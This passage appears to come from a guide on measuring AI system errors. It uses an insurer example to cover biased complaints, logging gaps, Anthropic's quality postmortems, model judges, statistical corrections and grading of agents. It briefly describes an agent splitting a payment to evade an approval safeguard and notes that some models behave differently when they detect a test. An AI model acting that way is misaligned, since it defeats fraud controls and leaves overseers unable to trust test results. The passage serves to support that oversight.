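With a step size of 0.01 and 700 errors a month, the gap could be up to 17 percentage points after one month and up to 1.4 points after a year. The limit holds even if the system's confidence scores are poor, although poor scores mean more checking. By comparison, an insurer that checked decisions at random would have to check 80% of them to catch 80% of the errors. In experiments on screening harmful requests, annotating text and labelling data, the method stayed within its limit with far less checking than the alternatives. But the proof assumes that the expert always recognises and corrects an error, and the guarantee is weak where errors are rare.

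### Outcomes that the system changes

Sometimes nobody can establish afterwards whether a system's output was correct, because the output changed what happened. Suppose a hospital's AI system warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. The doctors act on the warnings and prevent 40 of those 60 cases, so only 20 patients deteriorate. An analyst who compares the warnings with the outcomes will conclude that 80 were false alarms, when only 40 were, and this error grows with each case the doctors prevent.

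The insurer's system can also change which claims people submit. Suppose it wrongly denies 100 luggage claims a month from customers of one airline, and half of these customers learn not to bother claiming. Total wrongful denials fall from 500 to 450 a month, even though the system hasn't improved. A random sample of claims will not reveal the problem, because it can't include claims that nobody submitted.

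A lender's model may change how later applicants behave, and the lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts, a problem known as selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses the two problems together and describes learning from the accepted applicants alone as a naive solution.

A hospital can get a clean measurement by running the system for a few weeks before launch and recording its warnings without showing them to doctors. After launch, withholding warnings may be unethical if staff believe that they save lives. Specialists can instead read each patient's chart up to the moment of the warning and judge whether the patient was already deteriorating. This is slower and depends on their judgement, but it does not deprive anyone of treatment. The insurer can track how many claims each group of customers submits and call some customers who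 have stopped submitting them.

### Complaints and ratings

The people who complain about a system are often not typical of the people it harms. The insurer's system wrongly denies 12% of the 1,000 claims from people writing in a second language and about 4% of the rest. Suppose that winning an appeal requires a formal letter, so only 6 of the 120 wrongly denied claimants in the first group succeed, compared with 94 of the 380 others. Successful appeals would then put the error rate at 0.6% for people writing in a second language and 1.0% for everyone else. A manager who used appeals to check for unfair treatment would wrongly conclude that the system treated people writing in a second language slightly better.

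Ratings can also fall when the system has not changed, because people come to expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a request and receive answers from two anonymous models. Visitors then vote for one answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The votes analysed were all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

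Voters became harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both years, and the share rose for every pair, going from 15.5% to 23.3% for the fourteen combined. But when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start.

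Earlier research attributed falling online ratings to changes in who writes the reviews, since enthusiasts tend to buy a product first. Chen and colleagues found that individual voters became harsher too, by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

The evidence has some gaps. The researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" could be several people in an office. They also could not read the requests. They controlled for language, difficulty and other recorded features, but visitors may have asked harder questions in ways these features did not capture.

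As a remedy, they tested using unchanged models as a reference. When they estimated each month's change in standards from other models and subtracted it, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. The insurer could similarly include 20 refusal letters from last year in every customer survey. If ratings of the old letters fall as much as ratings of the new ones, the cause is probably a change in customers' expectations rather than in the letters.

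### Gaps in the logs

A handler who reopens a claim also needs to know what the system did with it. The claim passes through an online form, a lookup tool, a language model and payment software, which may keep separate logs under separate reference numbers. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring. If the lookup tool returned an empty page but its log doesn't show this, the handler may blame the model for refusing the claim.

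Missing records also distort the totals. If a claim crashes the software before the system decides it, the claim may not be counted in the error rate, even though the customer is still waiting for money.

The insurer can fix much of this by using the same reference number for a claim at every step and saving the retrieved documents, the instructions and the model version with the decision. Each month, an analyst should check that the number of recorded results matches the number of claims received, so 10,000 claims should have 10,000 results.

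### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models began reporting worse answers. At first, the company could not tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

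From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to a model called Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in traffic on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. On 25 August, engineers introduced a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. On the same day, they released new code that exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. This fault sometimes caused the step that finds the most probable next words to return the wrong ones.

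Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releasing changes to small groups first, but none of this detected the problems users were reporting. The company says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed despite a bad step. The company also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes.

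How serious a fault looks depends on whether it is counted by request or by user. A routing fault sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong kind of server, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because someone whose request had reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back to it. An average over all requests would not show that these users had more trouble.

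The compiler fault was also erratic. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Suppose an insurance clerk investigates a complaint by submitting the claim again. If the system gets that claim wrong one time in 20, she would need 59 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing the error, and she would still miss it if every try went to a healthy server. She should examine the stored original output and send any repeat tests by the route that customers' claims take.

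Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but engineers then learn mostly from people who choose to report a problem. The company promised better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These evaluations can use prepared questions, so nobody has to read a customer's conversation. The insurer has an easier time because its handlers read claim files as part of their job and can remove personal details before sending a case to the supplier.

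### Another missed decline in 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users of Claude Code had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in the software around its models:

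| Change | What happened | What the company's tests had found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | Users found the tool less intelligent; reversed on 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much less waiting |
| 26 March: deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful; fixed on 10 April | Nothing; the bug passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
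| 16 April: an instruction to keep answers short | The quality of code fell; reversed on 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

The tests had detected a small loss of quality from the March reduction in reasoning, so measurement did not fail. Anthropic thought the loss was worth the time saved, and many users disagreed. Better tests would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about how to weigh quality against time.

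The tests did not catch the problems with the other two changes. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so finding the cause took over a week. Engineers found the effect of the instruction to be brief only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

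Both accounts come from the company, which has an interest in presenting its problems as understood and fixed. Its admission that its tests failed is more convincing because it is embarrassing. In both episodes, the users who complained were right that something had changed, but the Chatbot Arena votes suggest that dissatisfaction can also grow when nothing has changed. An overseer should treat a rise in complaints as a reason to check a sample of outputs, not as an error rate.

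After the second episode, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised broader evaluations for every change to the tool's standing instructions, and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less intelligent. These steps should help, but some models behave differently when they detect a test, so overseers need to check good test results against real use.

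*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) suggests checking the tests themselves by taking a random fraction of the changes that an organisation would normally release on test results alone and A/B testing them with real users before full release. Suppose the insurer receives 20 updates a year that pass its tests. It could pick five at random and, for a month each, split all claims evenly between the new version and the old one. Handlers would then decide a sample of the claims from each half again. If the new versions make more errors than the old ones, the insurer's tests are not good enough to justify releasing the other 15 without a trial.

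## Grading samples of output with people and with AI models

When a handler reopens a claim to check whether the system decided it correctly, she makes a judgement that a colleague might not share. The insurer's measured error rate therefore depends on its graders as well as on its AI system.

### Drawing the sample

The insurer has budgeted for 500 checks a month. That is enough to grade a random sample of 400 claims and have a second handler separately grade 100 of them, so an analyst can see how often the handlers agree. In *iRULER* (2026), two English tutors graded essays on a similar plan. Both marked the same 24, and they split another 72 between them.

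A random sample contains few cases from small groups. About 40 of the 400 claims will come from people writing in a second language. If the system wrongly denies 12% of their claims, the handlers will find about five such errors, which is too few to distinguish that rate from the 4% for other customers. The insurer therefore draws another 160 claims at random from this group, which adds about 53 hours of grading.

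The analyst then has to weight the errors, as she did when handlers checked denials more often than payments. Each error counts 5 times for people writing in a second language (1,000 claims / 200 graded) and 25 times for everyone else (9,000 / 360). Suppose the handlers find 24 wrongful denials among the 200 claims and 15 among the 360. The weighted total is 24 × 5 + 15 × 25 = 495, or about 5% of the month's claims. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 39 / 560 = 7%, which is above the insurer's 6% threshold and would set off the emergency checks by mistake.

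### Writing the rubric and training the graders

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a reviewer grades an output. The insurer's rubric has three questions, each with a yes-or-no answer:

- Does the policy cover this kind of loss?
- Did the loss happen while the policy was in force?
- Do the documents support the customer's account?

A claim is valid if all three answers are yes. The handler answers the questions without seeing what the system decided, and the analyst then compares the handler's result with the system's decision.

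Graders need to read the whole output, because extracts can hide contradictions. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, used AI models to grade reports by SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their own team runs. To save money, they at first gave the models only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. Based on those extracts, 18 of 20 reports seemed free of contradictions. When the models read the same 20 reports in full, only one seemed free of them.

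Before the handlers' grades count, a supervisor has them practise on old claims and discuss the ones they grade differently. After that they grade independently, because their agreement would mean little if one could see the other's marks.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two handlers grade the same 100 claims, with these results:

| | Second handler: system wrong | Second handler: system right |
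|---|---|---|
| First handler: system wrong | 5 | 5 |
| First handler: system right | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 claims, which sounds good. But two people who each marked 10% of claims wrong at random would also agree on most of them, because both would usually mark a claim right. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

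Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The low figure reflects a real problem, because the handlers agreed on only five of the 15 claims that at least one of them marked wrong.

The same 90% agreement can also occur with a much higher kappa. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), an AI model and the paper's author agreed on 90% of 50 answers, with a kappa of 0.79. Those figures imply a chance agreement of only about 53%, because the grades were more evenly split. Anyone who reports agreement on rare errors should therefore include kappa or the full table with the percentage.

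Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" and one above 0.8 "almost perfect", but these labels are conventions. Even trained experts can score below these thresholds. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts graded conversations that tested conflict resolution and project management, and their kappas were still between 0.45 and 0.64 after several rounds of training.

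### Settling disputes and revising the rubric

A senior handler examines the ten disputed claims and finds that the system was wrong on two of them. Adding the five errors that both handlers identified brings the total to seven in 100. She also notices that most of the disputes involve photographed receipts with unreadable dates, which the rubric does not mention. She adds a rule about them, and the handlers grade a fresh batch to see whether they agree more often.

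Pan and colleagues followed a similar procedure to sort survey answers about what agents do. Three people labelled each answer independently, with an average kappa of 0.64, and a fourth settled the cases they could not agree on. Most disputes concerned agents that fitted two categories, such as finance and corporate services.

If the handlers still disagree after several revisions, the insurer should publish the error rate as a range. In the table above, the range is from 5%, counting only claims that both handlers marked wrong, to 15%, counting claims that at least one marked wrong. Handlers can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they learned the luggage clause from the same mistaken supervisor, so someone from outside the team should regrade a few of the claims on which they agree.

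Evidence conflicts on whether yes-or-no questions improve agreement. Ren and Ahn had two AI models classify how users' conversations with SharpInsight had gone. Kappa was 0.63 when the models chose the overall outcome directly, and 0.81 when they answered small factual questions and a fixed rule determined the outcome from their answers. But in *RECITE* (2026), which compared an AI model's grades of revised eligibility criteria with those of ten experts, kappa was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4 and only 0.29 on a yes-or-no grade.

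Part of that gap arises because the version of kappa used for the scale gives credit for near misses. The questions also differed. Deciding whether a revision is acceptable overall takes a broad judgement, and a yes-or-no grade discards information about partly correct answers, while whether a user repeated a request is a matter of fact. The insurer's three questions are closer to the factual kind, although "support" in the third leaves some room for opinion.

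### Criteria drift

Graders often do not know exactly what they are looking for until they have graded some outputs. In a study by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), *Who Validates the Validators?*, nine professionals who build products with language models graded a model's attempts to pick out names from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns.

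Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

This is awkward for an insurer that signed its specification in March so that nobody could adjust the measures later. Suppose the handlers treat a claim with an unreadable receipt as invalid in April, but by June they accept a bank statement instead. Some denials that counted as correct in April would count as wrongful in June. The wrongful denial rate might rise from 5% to 6% even though the system has not changed.

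Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine criteria before grading. Nine people working on much the same task are weak evidence for such a general claim, and an insurance policy settles more questions in advance than a request to find names in tweets does. But the unreadable receipts show that even a detailed policy leaves gaps.

The insurer can keep its measure, "wrongful denials as a share of all claims", fixed while adding rules for borderline cases to the rubric. Most of these rules should come from the practice rounds, before any grades count. When a rule changes later, the handlers can regrade the April claims it affects, so that April and June are comparable. Ren and Ahn do something similar with software that numbers each version of a definition and recalculates the results that depend on it.

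### What a sample of 400 can show

Suppose the handlers settle their disputes and find 28 errors in the 400 claims, or 7%. Another random sample would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is:

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / sample size)

The 95% margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 400) = 0.025, so the interval runs from roughly 4.5% to 9.5%, or from 450 to 950 errors a month.

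That may be too wide for the decisions the insurer has to make. If 20 of the 28 errors are wrongful denials, their rate is 5%, with an interval from about 2.9% to 7.1%. The system's true rate could be as low as the staff's 3% or above the 6% threshold. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims. To estimate the overall error rate to within one percentage point, handlers would have to grade about 2,500 claims a month, which is full-time work for five people.

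Rare errors are harder still. Suppose the handlers look for serious errors, such as a letter that reveals another customer's medical details, and find none in 400 claims. If the true rate were 0.75%, a sample of 400 would still contain no serious error about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0075)^400 ≈ 0.05

The insurer can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75%, or 75 such letters a month. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. For errors this serious, the insurer should also use software to search all 10,000 letters, for instance for names that do not belong to the claimant.

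### AI models as graders

An AI model used as a grader, called a model judge, can grade all 10,000 claims for far less than handlers would cost. Engineers write a prompt that contains the rubric, the claim file and perhaps a few expert-graded examples. In it, they instruct the model to answer each question and quote the passage that supports its answer. Like the handlers, the judge should not see the system's decision. Ordinary software then flags every claim on which the judge and the system differ.

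Small changes in a prompt can alter the grades, so engineers should test several versions. Shankar and colleagues built a tool that does this. A language model drafts several checks for each criterion while the user marks some outputs good or bad. The tool then selects the check that catches the largest number of bad outputs without failing more than 20% of the good ones. Some checks are ordinary code, which several study participants found easier to trust because they could read and edit it. The insurer could use code to check whether the date of a loss falls within the policy period and use the model to check the documents.

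Researchers have found several biases in model judges:

- **Order and format.** Shankar and colleagues cite work in which the order of the options consistently affected which one a model preferred, and harmless changes in formatting affected its answers. Engineers can run each comparison in both orders and discard the results that change.
- **Self-preference.** Models tend to favour their own outputs. Ren and Ahn recommend a jury of models from different families, although the two models they compared in their own case study were both versions of Claude.
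- **Leniency.** In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a judge's scores for answers to business cases were on average 6.4 percentage points more generous than human graders' scores. If the insurer's judge understated errors by that much, a 7% error rate would look like 0.6%.
- **Avoiding extremes.** Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, note that model judges give overly similar grades and avoid the ends of a scale.

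Shankar and colleagues also describe a paper by MIT researchers claiming that the language model GPT-4 could ace the university's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Critics debunked it within hours, pointing out that it relied on GPT-4 to grade its own answers. The insurer would take a similar risk if it built its judge on the model that decides its claims, because the judge and the claims model might misread the same clause.

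### How well model judges agree with experts

To check a judge, experts grade a random sample of the outputs it graded, without seeing its grades. The analyst then compares how well the judge agrees with the experts to how well the experts agree with one another. The table gives kappas from four papers published in 2026. Of the two not yet introduced, *BLUEX v2* (2026) covers answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) covers scientific laws proposed by AI models.

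| Source | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, three scores | 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 | 0.62–0.88, 0.82–0.91 and 0.74–0.90 |
| *RECITE*, scale from 0 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.53–0.82 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 |
| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Similar to the experts | 0.45–0.64 |

In three of the four, the judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. It did clearly worse on the Brazilian exams, where its main mistake was accepting answers that the human graders rejected.

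If experts often disagree, an AI judge that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other has passed only a weak test. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts chose the better of two AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The test used just ten pairs of reports. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a paper on German tax law, some of the human graders' scores were only weakly related to each other, yet the judge's scores tracked the graders' average closely (rank correlation 0.72 on 59 statements). Averaging reduces the effect of each grader's quirks, so the insurer would do well to check its judge against the average score of several handlers.

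A judge can also be worse at grading AI output than human work. *BenGER* (2026) tested a judge on written solutions to German legal problems. The judge's scores for whether a solution reached the correct result had a correlation with human graders' scores of 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for those written by AI models. In a stricter test of whether the judge could replace an expert, it passed on the human solutions but failed on the AI ones. An insurer that tested its judge only on its staff's old decisions could therefore overestimate how well the judge grades AI output.

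Most of these researchers were checking a judge that they then used for their main results, so they had a reason to hope it would pass. None of the papers concerns insurance claims. The papers justify trying a model judge, but the insurer has to measure how well its own judge performs.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the insurer's judge flags 10.25% of the month's decisions as wrong. To turn this into an error rate, the analyst needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong decisions it flags (here 0.80), and its specificity, which is the share of correct decisions it leaves unflagged (here 0.95).

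If 700 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, the judge flags 560 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,300 correct decisions, which is 465. Together these make 1,025 flags, or 10.25%. In general:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

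Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the insurer, this is (0.1025 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0525 / 0.75 = 7%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. The insurer needs the interval because it has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the 400 claims that handlers also graded, of which only 28 were wrong. The paper's variance formula gives a margin of about 3.2 percentage points around the 7%. The handlers' grades alone gave a margin of 2.5 points, so in this case the insurer would do better to ignore the judge.

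Lee and colleagues found the same in practice. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one based on human grades alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A better judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, would shrink the insurer's margin to about 1.3 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

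A more general method, prediction-powered inference, does not require the analyst to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and it also works for scores on a scale. She takes the judge's average over all outputs and subtracts its average excess over the experts in the sample that both graded:

estimate = judge's rate on all claims − (judge's rate in the sample − experts' rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 41 of the 400 sampled claims (10.25%) and the handlers find 28 errors. The judge's count is 13 claims, or 3.25 percentage points, too high, so the estimated error rate is 10.25 − 3.25 = 7%.

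A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much the judge's grades should influence the result:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the simpler method above. The analyst chooses the value that makes the margin smallest, which for the insurer is about 0.5. Suppose that, by chance, the judge flags 45 of the 400 sampled claims, or 11.25%, compared with 10.25% of all claims. The sample probably has a higher error rate than the full set of claims, so the estimate falls from 7% to about 6.5%.

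The formulas in the papers by Lee and by Chen and their colleagues give these margins for the insurer, with 400 claims graded by handlers and all 10,000 by the judge:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Handlers' grades alone | 2.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 3.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.5 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples. But even PPI++ saves the insurer only about 250 expert grades a month, since handlers working alone would need to grade roughly 650 claims to reach the same margin. At 20 minutes a claim, that saving is worthwhile, but it is much smaller than one might expect from grading 10,000 claims.

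### When the corrections fail

The sensitivity and specificity correction becomes unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance. The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is then close to zero, so small errors in the flagged rate cause large errors in the corrected estimate. With a divisor of 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by 20 points. The formula can also give impossible results. If the insurer's judge flagged only 4% of decisions, the corrected error rate would be negative.

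The correction can also mislead when the analyst reuses sensitivity and specificity measured on an old system for a new one. Suppose the insurer installs an update that still gets 7% of claims wrong, but the judge wrongly flags more of its correct decisions, so specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The judge now flags 12.1% of decisions. If the analyst still uses 0.95, she will report an error rate of 9.5% and may wrongly withdraw the update.

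Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this when comparing two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw grades from the judge model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a divisor of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++, with separate expert grades for each model, estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, and its interval did not include the true difference.

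Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when either measure is low or differs between systems. He warns that good values do not guarantee a good estimate. The two models were almost equally accurate on mathematics questions, and the divisors were higher and did not differ clearly, but the shared correction still indicated with confidence that Gemma was behind.

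Prediction-powered inference has a different weakness. It requires the experts' sample to resemble the claims under study. Suppose the handlers grade a set of difficult claims, 14% of which the system got wrong. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would overstate the error rate in that set by only 1.5 points, because the errors it misses offset more of its false alarms. Subtracting 1.5 points from 10.25% gives 8.75% instead of 7%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction for this reason, since it still gives 7% as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

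Drawing a new random sample every month, as the insurer does, deals with both problems because each sample reflects the current claims and the current version of the system. No statistical correction helps if the handlers' grades are wrong, since all of these methods use those grades as the truth.

### Sending uncertain cases to experts

In Pan and colleagues' case studies, every team that used a model judge combined it with human review. The judge gave a confidence score for each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of these teams runs the agent that helps clinicians get approval from health insurers.

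The insurer could use 300 of its 500 monthly checks on the claims where the judge is least confident and the other 200 on a random sample of the remaining 9,700. Suppose handlers overturn 135 of the judge's grades in the first group and ten in the second. Each of those ten represents 48.5 claims, so the judge has probably misgraded about 485 claims on which it seemed confident. Without the random checks, the insurer might think it had corrected nearly all the judge's mistakes when it had corrected only about a fifth.

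The judge's confidence is still useful in this example, since handlers overturn 45% of its uncertain grades and 5% of the others. Handlers should not know which group a claim comes from, because they may be quicker to find a mistake if they expect one.

Dividing the checks this way corrects more individual grades but measures the error rate less precisely, because only 200 of the 500 checks cover 97% of the claims. An insurer that mainly wants to repay wrongly refused customers should send handlers more of the uncertain cases. An insurer that has to decide whether the system has crossed its 6% threshold should spend more of the checks on the random sample.

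## Judging agents that carry out long tasks

The insurer's graders check one decision for each small claim, but an agent on a longer job may make dozens of decisions before it produces anything to check. Suppose the insurer also receives 200 burst-pipe claims a month and tries out an agent on them. The agent takes about 20 steps over two weeks for each claim, including reading the policy, asking the customer for photographs, booking a surveyor, comparing repair quotes, and paying the plumber. A handler needs four hours for the same work.

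A single result can hide many of an agent's decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. At the end of the month, the machine had lost money. The loss doesn't show that Claude had found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, but also sold metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked. An overseer who saw only the loss would not know what to fix, and higher drink sales could have produced a profit despite the same mistakes.

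Mistakes also compound. If the agent gets each of its 20 steps right 99% of the time, it handles 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of claims correctly, assuming that mistakes are independent and any one of them spoils the claim. At 95% per step, it handles only 36% correctly. If the agent, or a handler watching it, catches and repairs half of the mistakes at 99% per step, the success rate rises from 82% to 0.995^20 ≈ 90%.

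An agent can also reach the right result by forbidden means. Suppose the insurer requires a manager's approval for any payment above 2,000. The agent could avoid waiting for approval by splitting the plumber's 3,000 repair bill into two payments of 1,500. The plumber receives the correct amount, but the agent has evaded a safeguard against fraud.

### Grading the result, the steps or both

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, describes three kinds of evidence a grader can use: what the agent delivered, the state of the files and databases it worked on, and the record of its actions.

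Grading the final state means checking what the agent left behind. In AndroidWorld, a test for agents that operate phones, a messaging task counts as complete only when the intended message is in the phone's message database. This is safer than accepting the agent's report that it sent the message. For a burst-pipe claim, a handler works out what the insurer should have paid and compares that with the payment records. She should also compare the customer's file with its earlier version, in case the agent changed something it wasn't asked to, such as a bank account number.

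Grading the steps means reading the log and judging each action by what the agent knew at the time. This would reveal the two payments of 1,500. But a log has no entry for a step that the agent left out, so a grader who marks only the listed actions may not notice that nobody booked a surveyor. She may also count one mistake many times, because an agent that misreads the customer's excess (the part of a loss that the customer bears) in its first step will get every later calculation wrong. If she marks the log against one standard route, she will penalise an agent that found a different but acceptable one.

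The table compares the methods for one burst-pipe claim, assuming that a handler needs 30 minutes to check the final state and 10 minutes to check each step.

| | Final state | Steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grader records | Whether the right people received the right amounts, and what else changed | Whether each action was allowed and sensible | The result and how the agent reached it |
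| What the grader can miss | Forbidden shortcuts; mistakes that happened to cancel out | Omitted steps; sensible steps that add up to a wrong result | Anything the logs and databases do not contain |
| Handler's time | 30 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Cost at 40 an hour | 20 | 133 | 153 |

Using both methods on all 200 claims would take 767 hours a month. Handlers could do the work themselves in 800 hours, so the agent would save only 33 hours.

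A less time-consuming plan is to check the final state of every claim and the steps of a random 20, which takes 167 hours, about one handler's full-time work. Software can also search all 200 logs for shortcuts that the insurer already knows about, such as two payments to one plumber on the same day. The 20 full readings are mainly for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but if ten of the 200 claims involve an unfamiliar shortcut, a random sample of 20 will miss all ten about a third of the time. A model judge could read the other 180 logs, provided the insurer has checked its grades against those of handlers.

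The weight given to an agent's steps, relative to the final state, should depend on what the agent can do. If it only drafts a repair plan for a handler to approve, the insurer can judge it mostly by the final state. If it can move money or send customers' details to outside firms, the insurer also needs to know what steps it took, because some of those actions do harm even when the claim is resolved correctly.

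### Succeeding on every attempt

An agent that handles 90% of claims correctly sounds dependable. But a landlord who submits eight claims over several winters wants the insurer to get all eight right. Repeated reliability is the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, it is:

repeated reliability = (success rate per attempt)^k

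If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the landlord's chance of getting eight correct results is 0.9^8 = 43%. To raise that chance to 90%, the agent would have to succeed 98.7% of the time.

Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in how consistently they handle each claim. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every claim, while another always succeeds on 90% of claims and always fails on the other 10%, which involve flats above shops. If a tester runs a copy of each claim eight times, the first agent will succeed on all eight runs for about 43% of the claims, and the second for 90%.

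The second agent is much easier to oversee because the insurer can send claims for flats above shops to handlers and leave the rest to the agent. The first agent is equally likely to get any type of claim wrong, so handlers would have to look for mistakes in all of them. Running each agent several times on the same claims shows this difference, whereas one run on each claim gives 90% for both.

Unlike the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, repeated reliability gives credit only for success.

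An overseer needs to know both an agent's average success rate and how often it succeeds on every attempt, because the two figures can be far apart. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra model answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. The model's average success rate on that test could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed every attempt at the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

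Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five runs of a test claim, and an analyst wants to estimate its chance of succeeding three times in a row. Cubing 80% gives 51%, but with so few runs this method gives answers that are too high on average. She can instead count the ways to choose three of the five runs. There are ten, and four contain only successes, so her estimate is 40%.

Test runs also need to cover the conditions the agent will meet. Anthropic later repeated the vending-machine experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO". Gardhouse and colleagues write that performance improved substantially in the company's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Anthropic might not have been able to predict this from more runs in its own offices.

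### Agreeing on the scoring rule

Graders need to know in advance whether a correct result reached by forbidden means counts as a success. Suppose that of the 200 burst-pipe claims, the agent handles 170 correctly and within the rules, handles ten correctly except that it splits a payment to avoid approval, and gets 20 wrong. Its success rate is 90% if the ten count as successes and 85% if they count as failures. The landlord's chance of eight successes is 43% in the first case and 27% in the second.

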